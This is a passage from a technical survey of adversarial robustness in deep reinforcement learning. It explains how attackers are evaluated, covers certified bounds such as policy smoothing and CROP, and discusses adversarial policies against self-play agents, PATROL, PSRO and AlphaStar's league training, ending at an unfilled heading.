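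For each defence, the researchers listed the 5% of attacker configurations (about 22) that lowered the return most. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share four entries have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were rarely the best against another. Reusing attacker settings from an earlier paper is therefore a poor test of a new defence. Chance may explain part of the low overlap, since two attackers trained with the same settings can differ in strength.

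The full evaluation trained each PA-AD configuration three times and added 600 attackers of the type used in ATLA and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. Each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers in total, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The table gives the lowest return on Walker2d under each type of attacker.

| Training | Robust Sarsa | ATLA's attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 803 | 401 | 591 |
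| RADIAL | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| ATLA | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| WocaR | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Tested with ATLA's attacker alone, PA-ATLA would have scored 4,701, nearly three times its lowest score, and ranked well above Advis. Across the three robots and six defences, Robust Sarsa did the most damage in 10 of 18 cases, ATLA's attacker in seven and PA-AD in only one, even though PA-AD had the most attackers.

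Thorough testing takes about 8,300 processor-hours per robot. The researchers tried a smaller random search against PA-ATLA, with 7 to 56 Robust Sarsa configurations instead of the full grid of 144. The larger samples came close to the strongest attack from the grid, but none beat it. Even the full evaluation may slightly overstate the defences' robustness, because the researchers used the same attackers to choose each defence's final settings.

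### Averaging over the worst attackers

When each agent has hundreds of scores, the choice of summary matters. Suppose agent A scores 3,000 against 95 attackers and 100 against the other five, while agent B scores 2,500 against all 100. A has the higher mean, 2,855, but it fails almost completely against five attackers. Andam and colleagues compared five real agents and found that an agent with such failures ranked first by both mean and median.

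One proposed measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. At $\alpha=0.05$, agent A scores 100 and agent B scores 2,500. At $\alpha=0.5$, A scores 2,710 and again scores higher than B. A small $\alpha$ suits tasks where a single failure is unacceptable. For an agent trained with A3C and the smoothness penalty on Walker2d, the lowest return under Robust Sarsa was 714, the average over the worst 1% of attackers was 750, and the average over the worst 5% was 993.

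CVaR depends on the collection of attackers as well as on the agent. If someone adds 100 badly tuned attackers against which A earns 3,000, A's CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ rises from 100 to 1,550. Adding attackers can't raise the minimum, which remains the tightest upper limit on worst-case return, but a single unusual result can determine it.

### A common library for attacks and defences

RoAd-RL, the library by Mohan and colleagues, makes results easier to compare by running every combination of policy, attack and defence through the same code. Its main score is the average return over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the clean return, so a score of 1 means no loss. The benchmark ran 600 episodes for each of its 192 combinations.

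In the lunar-landing task, PGD lowered SAC's score to 0.59. Averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75, more than any other filter. Rounding observations to 4 bits instead lowered a DQN's score under FGSM from 0.79 to 0.55, and a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered it to −2.02. In the motorway task, FGSM did not lower SAC's score until the researchers added the same detector, which cut the score to 0.15.

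Some of the scores could mislead. PPO scored at least 1.28 under every attack in the lunar-landing task, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to a poorly trained policy that small perturbations happened to improve. On the motorway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and filter. The filters distort observations too, so this policy probably hardly reacts to its observations. One-step FGSM also hurt the lunar-landing DQN more than ten-step PGD did (0.79 against 0.85), which suggests that PGD was missing the worst perturbations. The attacks target the policy without accounting for the filter, and none of them learns to plan ahead, so an adaptive attacker might undo the gain from averaging.

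### Attacks on agents with a world model

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family. These agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to their actions, and they learn to act partly by practising in situations that the model generates. Each agent also keeps an internal summary of what it has observed, so a corrupted image can affect its decisions after the attack has stopped.

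The benchmark tests agents that act from camera images on 20 simulated tasks, using attacks with five different aims. The table shows how often attacks with each aim were the most damaging across the 80 agent-task pairs.

| Aim of the attack | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| Lower the agent's estimate of the state's value | 32 |
| Make its choice of action more random | 28 |
| Change its action probabilities as much as possible | 12 |
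| Shift its internal summary | 4 |
| Make the summary conflict with the model's prediction | 4 |

An evaluation that attacked only the action probabilities would have overstated robustness in 68 of the 80 cases. Attacks that lower the value estimate may work so well because the policy relies on the same internal features, so an image altered to lower the estimate also changes the action. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent, averaged 0.82 out of 1 on ten control tasks under random noise and 0.35 under the value attack.

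The attack's effect also depended on its timing. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 when the attacker perturbed every frame, 0.75 when it perturbed only the first half of the episode and 0.81 when it perturbed only the second half. Perturbing every fourth frame left the score at 0.94. The timed attack of 2017 did far more damage by perturbing about a quarter of the frames, but it was limited to moments when the agent's decision mattered.

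The researchers also tried cleaning the images with JPEG compression, a median filter or added noise. Compression and the median filter recovered part of the lost return, but they recovered much less when the attacker took the filter into account. These agents had no adversarial training, so the benchmark does not show how well such training would protect them.

### Guaranteed minimum returns

No amount of testing can rule out a stronger attack. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a minimum for whole episodes, even if the attack changes some of the agent's actions. Their agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before it acts. The attacker can divide its perturbations $\eta_t$ among the steps as it likes, provided that their total size $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\eta_t\|_2^2}$ is at most $B$. If the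 agent succeeds with probability $p$ without an attack, its probability of success under any such attack is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The noise helps because it hides small perturbations. In the worst case, success depends entirely on one number in the first observation. Suppose the agent succeeds whenever the noise in that number is below $1.645\sigma$, which happens 95% of the time. If an attacker adds $\sigma$ to the number, the agent succeeds only when the noise is below $0.645\sigma$, which happens 74% of the time. Real games rarely depend so heavily on one number, but Kumar and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the game. They also proved that an attacker who reacts to earlier noise and actions cannot lower the success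 rate any further.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used the same kind of noise to derive several guarantees. One limits how fast the average return can fall as the attack grows:

$$\text{average without attack}-\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{B}{\sigma}\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min}),$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The table applies both formulas to an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack.

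| Total attack size | Policy smoothing | CROP's average bound |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 87% | 55% |
| $\sigma$ | 74% | 15% |
| $2\sigma$ | 36% | no guarantee |

Longer episodes weaken these guarantees. An attacker who can make a change of size $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. With $\sigma=10\varepsilon$, a 95% success rate gives a guarantee of 74% for 100 steps, 36% for 400 and 6% for 1,000. Kumar and colleagues certified Pong for a single point, which takes about 100 steps, and found that the certificates did not scale to full games.

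The guarantees also cover much smaller attacks than those used in the usual Atari tests. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one grey level is an attack of size 0.33, or 3.3 over 100 frames. Guaranteeing even the 74% against the 100-frame attack would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.3, more than three times the difference between black and white.

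Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents and measured much higher returns than the certificates guaranteed, but they could not tell whether the guarantees were too low or the attack was too weak. The certificates were still useful, because on Pong and CartPole they guaranteed higher returns than undefended agents achieved under attack.

### Searching every possible episode

CROP can give a tighter guarantee when the environment is deterministic. It averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation, then calculates the smallest perturbation that might change the action:

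$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right],$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged Q-values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $q_1=0.7$, $q_2=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the action is safe from any perturbation smaller than 0.026. For larger perturbations, the algorithm lists the actions that an attack might cause, follows every resulting sequence and reports the lowest return.

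Wu and colleagues applied this search to agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, the guaranteed return of the more robust agents equalled their return under PGD over a wide range of attack sizes. On Pong, the search gave guarantees only against small attacks. RADIAL had the strongest guarantees on Freeway, and the smoothness penalty trained with convex relaxation had the strongest on Pong. Some agents with the same return under PGD had very different guarantees. Similarly, SA-DQN scored 0 on RoadRunner by RADIAL's bound-based measure but 44,300 under PGD.

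### Certificates for cautious agents

A guaranteed average can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\left[e^{\beta R}\right],\qquad \beta<0,$$

where $R$ is the return and a more negative $\beta$ means more caution. A policy that earns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0 has an average return of 9, but a utility of only 4.5 at $\beta=-0.5$. A certain return of 5 has a utility of 5. The certificate builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average return by solving an optimisation problem.

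The researchers also trained agents with different degrees of caution. Moderate caution raised the certified minimum, especially against larger attacks, and did so even for the ordinary average return. In the lunar-landing task, the minimum rose as $\beta$ in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A machine-maintenance task, in which a repair costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 afterwards, suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine at a lower level of wear, so an error in the wear reading is less likely to change its decision. An overcautious agent repairs the machine too often.

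### Do hardened agents cope with ordinary visual changes?

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) argues that protecting an agent against small pixel perturbations can make it more fragile in other ways. Korkmaz altered Atari images by changing the brightness and contrast, blurring them, rotating or shifting them slightly, changing the perspective, or adding compression artefacts. None of these changes requires knowledge of the agent.

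One test on BankHeist and Pong compared two hardened agents, SA-DQN and RADIAL, with an ordinary agent when the game images were altered. The strength of each alteration had been chosen in earlier tests on ordinary agents. Every alteration except blurring reduced all three agents' scores by at least 88%, so those results are little help in judging which agent is more robust. The hardened agents did better under blurring. On BankHeist, SA-DQN lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary agent lost 98%. On Pong, SA-DQN lost 81%, RADIAL lost 90% and the ordinary agent lost 100%.

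The evidence for the objection comes from varying the strength of the perturbation. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel reduced a hardened agent's score to almost nothing but hardly affected an ordinary agent's. Korkmaz found the ordinary agents more robust over a wide range of other settings too. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training protects agents against fine-grained patterns but makes them more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness. This fits an earlier result in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), where the smallest perturbations that fooled hardened agents were concentrated in broader patterns.

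Two more of Korkmaz's papers found that hardened agents keep some of the weaknesses of ordinary agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a perturbation computed from an ordinary agent for the game CrazyClimber lowered a hardened agent's performance by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that adversarial training changed which areas of the image an agent is sensitive to but did not remove the sensitivity.

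These agents trained with a budget of one grey level, so their poor performance under brightness changes of 3 to 20 levels doesn't contradict any guarantee. But it still matters to a user whose undefended agent would have coped. The blurring result shows that hardening can also help outside its budget. So does the robot comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which a method trained against corrupted observations did best when the disturbance affected actions. An independent test on more games, including agents that also trained with brightness changes, would show how general Korkmaz's result is.

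### Does robustness have to reduce clean return?

Some loss is unavoidable when an attacker can make two situations that call for different actions look the same. In the two-room example, suppose the robot presses the button that suits the observed room with probability $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is between 0 and 1. Its expected return is $(1+d)/2$ without an attack and $(1-d)/2$ under the worst attack. The two returns add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

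CAR-DQN is based on the assumption that perturbations are too small to change which action is best. If so, adversarial training need not lower an agent's returns in the absence of perturbations. Consistent with this, RADIAL left these returns almost unchanged on four Atari games.

On robots, part of the loss in clean return looks avoidable. In the tests by Andam and colleagues on Hopper, the smoothness penalty gave higher clean and worst-case returns than RADIAL, ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR, so the lower clean returns of those four methods did not come with better protection. Only Advis had a better worst case than the penalty, but its clean return was lower. The results do not show whether another method could match both Advis's worst case and the penalty's clean return.

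Certifying an agent involves a similar choice, because the noise that provides the guarantee also obscures the agent's observations. Wu and colleagues found that agents on Freeway tolerate noise with a standard deviation ($\sigma$) of up to 1, while 0.01 to 0.03 suits most agents on Pong. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time with $\sigma=0.1$ and 90% with $\sigma=0.2$. The weaker noise guarantees a higher success rate against attacks of total size 0.1 (91% compared with 78%), but the stronger noise guarantees a higher rate against attacks of total size 0.3 (41% compared with 25%).

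## Why do agents trained by self-play lose to weak, unusual opponents?

An attacker may be able to play against an agent even without being able to alter its observations or push its body. Developers usually prepare game-playing agents for opponents through self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. They don't have to supply a stronger player, because the opponent improves along with the agent.

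Self-play also keeps games close, which helps learning. Chess ratings assume that each player $v$ has a skill $f(v)$ and beats player $w$ with probability

$$P(v\text{ beats }w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(f(v)-f(w))}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. A small gain in skill raises this probability about 25 times as much when the players are equal as when one already wins 99% of the time. An agent therefore learns little from an opponent it always beats.

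Developers who use self-play also assume that, because each new version learns to beat the one before it, it beats all earlier versions too (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*).

### Going round in circles

This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent always plays rock. A copy trained to beat it plays paper, the next copy plays scissors, and the third plays rock again. Each copy beats its predecessor, but the third is as exploitable as the original agent.

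A game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as non-transitive if there is at least one exception, where A draws with C or loses to it.

It helps to train an agent against older copies of itself as well as the latest one. If these opponents play rock, paper and scissors equally often, every move earns zero on average, so the agent has no reason to favour one. But if they have only played rock and paper, paper never loses to them, and the agent never practises against scissors.

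In most games, the outcome depends on both the players' skill and how their styles match up. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, like skill, and a cyclic part, like rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player's payoff is their skill minus their opponent's, plus 1 if their style wins or minus 1 if it loses. A beginner with skill 0 and a "paper" style beats an expert with skill 0.8 and a "rock" style, with a payoff of $0-0.8+1=0.2$. Against an expert with skill 0.8 and a "scissors" style, the beginner's payoff is −1.8.

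*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares games such as Go and StarCraft II to a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that skill.

### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for weak, unusual opponents that could beat agents trained by self-play in four simulated robot games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying upright after the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. The victims were existing agents that had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents.

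The attack holds the victim's policy fixed and trains a new agent against it with PPO. At the end of each game, the new agent gets a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw.

The attacker can observe the victim's actions but not its network's weights. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

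In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it beat most victims more often than the normal opponents did.

In Sumo Humans, a player who lies down loses immediately, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, a smaller share than the best normal opponents won.

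### Hiding the opponent from the victim

To find out why the victims lost, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a false, unchanging reading of its opponent's position. The runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing, but the blocker could still get in its way. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
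| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | about 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner made it worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, not through strength or physical obstruction. The result is also non-transitive, although the game seems to reward only skill. The adversary beats the runner that can see it but loses to the one that can't, which is the weaker runner in normal play.

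Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the losses. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

The researchers also recorded the activations, or outputs, of 128 neurons in the victim's network and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations were least likely when the victim faced the adversary. They were only slightly more likely when it faced the randomly moving opponent, even though that opponent rarely won most of its games. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make a victim fail, and the adversary must have found particularly harmful ones.

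The adversaries did much worse in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is better able to confuse the victim when it controls more of what the victim observes. The victim's observation includes 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent, but only 15 for those of an ant. However, the four-legged ant is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the result.

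### Retraining against one adversary

The natural defence is to continue the victim's training against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues continued training one runner against only the adversary, and another against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game.

Training reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10% against both runners. The runner that had trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner with mixed training kept more of that ability, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, about ten percentage points more than before.

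The researchers then repeated the attack on each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

This result shows that an agent's success against a known adversary is poor evidence of how it will do against a new one. It does not show that adversarial training is useless, because the defence test covered only one victim in one game and stopped after one round of retraining. The new adversaries also had to make physical contact, so retraining may have removed much of the runner's tendency to fall over just from seeing a strange opponent.

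Later work reported broader gains from retraining. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), victims retrained against a stronger type of adversary also resisted adversaries trained with other algorithms. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave suspected that earlier victims had faced too few kinds of adversary. They found that new adversaries needed more training to exploit victims that had trained against a larger population of opponents.

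### Estimating exploitability in large games

An adversary trained against a frozen victim approximates a best response, so its results give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. In a symmetric game, where equilibrium play guarantees winning half the time, an adversary that wins 90% of the time shows that the victim falls at least 40 percentage points short of that guarantee. A low win rate, such as 20%, could mean either that the victim is strong or that the adversary learned badly.

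Timbers and colleagues trained best responses with a tree search guided by a neural network. The search uses the victim's policy to predict the victim's moves. In games with hidden information, such as poker, it also uses that policy to work out which cards the victim is likely to hold. In seven small games where the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly, the method found about 95% to 99.9% of the exploitability of strategies close to equilibrium.

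Their experiments in Go show how far an estimate can fall short. They attacked two agents built in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. The weaker agent won only 23% of its games against the stronger one, but it seemed harder to exploit. The learned opponent won about 20% of games against the weaker agent and about 40% against the stronger one.

The researchers then changed only how the attacker trained. It first faced a victim that searched a single position before each move, then one that searched 10, and so on up to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. The low initial estimates mainly reflected how hard it was for the attacker to learn, so they are weak evidence about which agent was more robust.

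An attacker's learning curve can reveal differences between victims with similar exploitability. In a small poker game, a strategy that always folds had an exploitability of 1 and a more sophisticated strategy had 1.01, but the second was harder for a learned attacker to exploit.

### Training towards an equilibrium

If one round of retraining leaves new weaknesses, repeating it may not remove them. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen even in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim favours heads, the adversary always shows tails. Retraining makes the victim always show tails, so the next adversary always shows heads, and the victim switches back. Neither player learns the equilibrium strategy of showing each side half the time.

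PATROL instead aims directly for a Nash equilibrium, where no adversary can push the agent's expected return below the value of the game. It trains several policies for each side, two in the main experiments:

1. For each policy, find the strongest opponent among the other side's current policies.
2. Update the policy against that opponent with PPO.
3. Update a network that estimates the expected return, and repeat.
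4. At the end, play all the policies against one another and keep the strongest on each side.

The guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games in which both players move at the same time, so it does not cover turn-based games such as Go. It also requires a smooth value function, enough games to estimate returns accurately, and a limited learning rate. Even then, the guaranteed minimum return may be low, because an agent in an unfair game could reach equilibrium and still lose most of the time.

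The published proof also has a gap. It derives an inequality for two successive policies but then uses a different one, which relates the current policy to the equilibrium. The second inequality holds when the value function has a single peak for each player, but Guo and colleagues apply it to games where the value function lacks that shape. The algorithm can also miss the strongest opponent, because it searches only among the few policies in training, and none of them may resemble that opponent.

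The experiments are therefore the better evidence for PATROL. It reached the equilibrium in each of seven small games with known equilibria, including one with the payoff $x^2y^2-xy$, on which ordinary gradient training can get stuck. Versions of self-play and an older method called fictitious play settled on a fixed strategy in at most 5 of 14 cases.

Guo and colleagues also tested PATROL on the four robot games, a version of Pong and StarCraft II. New adversaries generally won less often against PATROL agents than against agents trained by self-play, although the two differed little in Sumo Ants. On average, the new adversaries also did worse than the opponents that had trained alongside the PATROL agents, as one would expect near an equilibrium. They no longer behaved strangely, which suggests that PATROL had removed the easiest ways to confuse its agents. But these tests used only two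 attack methods, and a better-trained attacker might win more often, as happened in Go.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents another defence with a proof, for a setting where the attacker may have only partial control of the opponent.

### Partners and bystanders

Self-play can also leave an agent dependent on the habits of its partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a cooperative agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with an unfamiliar partner. The agent relied on both players moving clockwise around each other, and the partner moved anticlockwise. The attack used to find such partners looked for ones that behaved reasonably, because an ordinary adversary could have lowered the score by not cooperating, which would have revealed nothing about the agent.

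An attacker does not have to be one of the players. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral bystanders in a StarCraft II battle and extra cars in a driving simulator. These agents could not see the whole environment or the victim's rewards. They learned from whether the victim failed its task, and a second network estimated how much each step had contributed to that outcome.

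In a one-on-one battle between soldiers, neutral soldiers cut the victim's win rate from 100% to 4%. On a simulated motorway, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%. Unlike the test with the hidden opponent, these results do not show that the victims were confused, because a car can also cause a failure by blocking the road.

Peng and colleagues then retrained a victim against a fixed group of attackers. Its win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without an attack. PATROL did better in the battle between single soldiers, where its agent won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. When the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the win rate under attack fell to 38%. PATROL's guarantee covers only two opposing players, so it does not rule out this loss of protection when others join the game.

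## Does training against many different opponents remove these weaknesses?

PATROL trained only two policies for each side, far too few to represent every way of playing a complicated game. Other researchers have trained agents against dozens or hundreds of opponents. Their methods share an idea from game theory. They keep the strategies found so far, calculate a mixture of them, and add a strategy that does well against that mixture.

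### Old strategies and new responses

The oldest version is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, both players find a best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, replaces the plain average with a calculated equilibrium. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, covered both with one algorithm, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which finds the responses by reinforcement learning:

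1. Start with one policy for each player, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of that player's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies and repeat from step 2.

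The rule in step 3 determines the method. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives the simplest form of self-play, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, and a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table gives double oracle.

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with rock and add paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains anything against this strategy, so the algorithm stops. Fictitious play repeats each move in longer and longer runs, but the overall proportions still approach one third.

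The mixture's exploitability stayed at 1 until double oracle added the third move. In larger games, exploitability can rise from one round to the next, and double oracle may have to add every deterministic strategy before it finishes.

### What the theory guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy in fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium. With finitely many strategies, double oracle reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds, because each round either adds a new strategy or confirms that no better response exists.

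Both results assume that the players find true best responses, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not find them. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that nothing guarantees the quality of a learned response. Suppose the best possible opponent would win 90% of games against the current mixture, but the learner never learns to win more than half. The algorithm then stops as if it had reached an equilibrium, and the payoff table does not show that a strategy is missing.

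The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) explains that training with populations depends on finding a sufficient subset of the game's strategies. The central objection to this approach is that a population can include only the strategies its members discover.

The guarantee also applies only to the mixture, not to the individual policies in it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, each policy only ever plays one move, so any policy released on its own is fully exploitable.

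Filling in the payoff table also takes much more computation as policies are added. With 50 policies per player, a two-player game has 2,500 pairings to test, and a three-player game has 125,000 combinations.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only what is near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it in a league of opponents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Every agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games.

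The league then trained 12 agents at once. For each of the game's three races, or factions, it had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The researchers wanted to make the main agents strong, while the exploiters only had to expose weaknesses and could themselves be easy to beat. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent "player". After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

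| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Reset to the imitation-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main players it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some of their past versions | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
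| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time |

Resetting an exploiter makes it search for a new weakness instead of refining an old trick.

When an agent $A$ trains against past players, the league favours the difficult ones. It picks player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C}f(P[A\text{ beats }C])},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p ,$$

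where the sum covers all the candidates and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose $p=2$ and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the opponents get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. An alternative weight, $x(1-x)$, favours evenly matched opponents and gives the same three 18%, 50% and 32%. The league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

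Favouring hard opponents lets an agent train often against rare exploits, even in a large league. Suppose an agent beats 899 past players 90% of the time, but beats a 900th, which has found a winning trick, only 10% of the time. Uniform sampling would match the agent with that player about once in 900 games. With $p=2$, they would meet about once in 12.

### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a simpler setting with one map and one race. The table gives the main agent's Elo rating, which measures playing strength, and the whole league's relative population performance. This second measure is the expected result when the league and a rival population each play their equilibrium mixture, so a higher value indicates a league that is harder to exploit.

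| League | Elo of main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

A second experiment used only main agents and varied how they chose their opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
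|---|---|---|
| Latest copy (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some of its earlier versions. Training against past players prevented much of this forgetting but produced a weaker agent, probably because it played many games against opponents it could already beat. Combining the two methods produced the strongest agent and the least forgetting.

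The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were not just cycling through the same strategies.

Much of the league's variety came from human data. In the simpler setting, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, well below the 603 of the game's built-in "elite" bot. With human data, the same kind of agent reached 1,540. The human games provided the starting policy and a range of build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) for the agents to practise. Training also penalised the agents for straying too far from human play. Reinforcement learning alone would probably have missed many of these strategies, since an agent that tries an unfamiliar type of unit usually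 plays worse until it has learned to use it.

### What human players still found

The final AlphaStar agents won 61 of 90 games on the public server and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly.

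Training against many different opponents did not remove all of AlphaStar's weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the published recordings, strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons near the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it often lacked information about its opponent's plans. Its developers had included the cannon rush among 17 strategies for testing the main agents.

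The two teams also differed on why the league's main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues, who saw the same trend in their own reimplementation, suspected that the exploiters were missing weaknesses that still existed.

To test this, a league called ROA-Star gave its exploiters specific build orders to practise. Some exploiters refined build orders that the main agent already often won with, and others learned ones that it could not yet carry out properly. These exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout the ten days compared. The original exploiters' decline was therefore weak evidence that few weaknesses remained.

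After ten days of training with the same computing resources, the ROA-Star main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player from either league, while the reimplemented AlphaStar won only 1% against its hardest opponent. Besides having better exploiters, ROA-Star learned to predict its opponent's hidden buildings and earned rewards for useful scouting, so the exploiters do not explain the whole difference.

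Huang and colleagues then trained ROA-Star for 50 days and invited three professional players to play 20 games each against it on one map, encouraging them to look for weaknesses. The agent did well at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned its habits. It won 32 of the 60 games and did not lose a majority to any player. None of them found a strategy that beat it consistently, but each had only 20 games to look for one, while a learned adversary can train for millions of steps.

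### Does a larger population make attacks more expensive?

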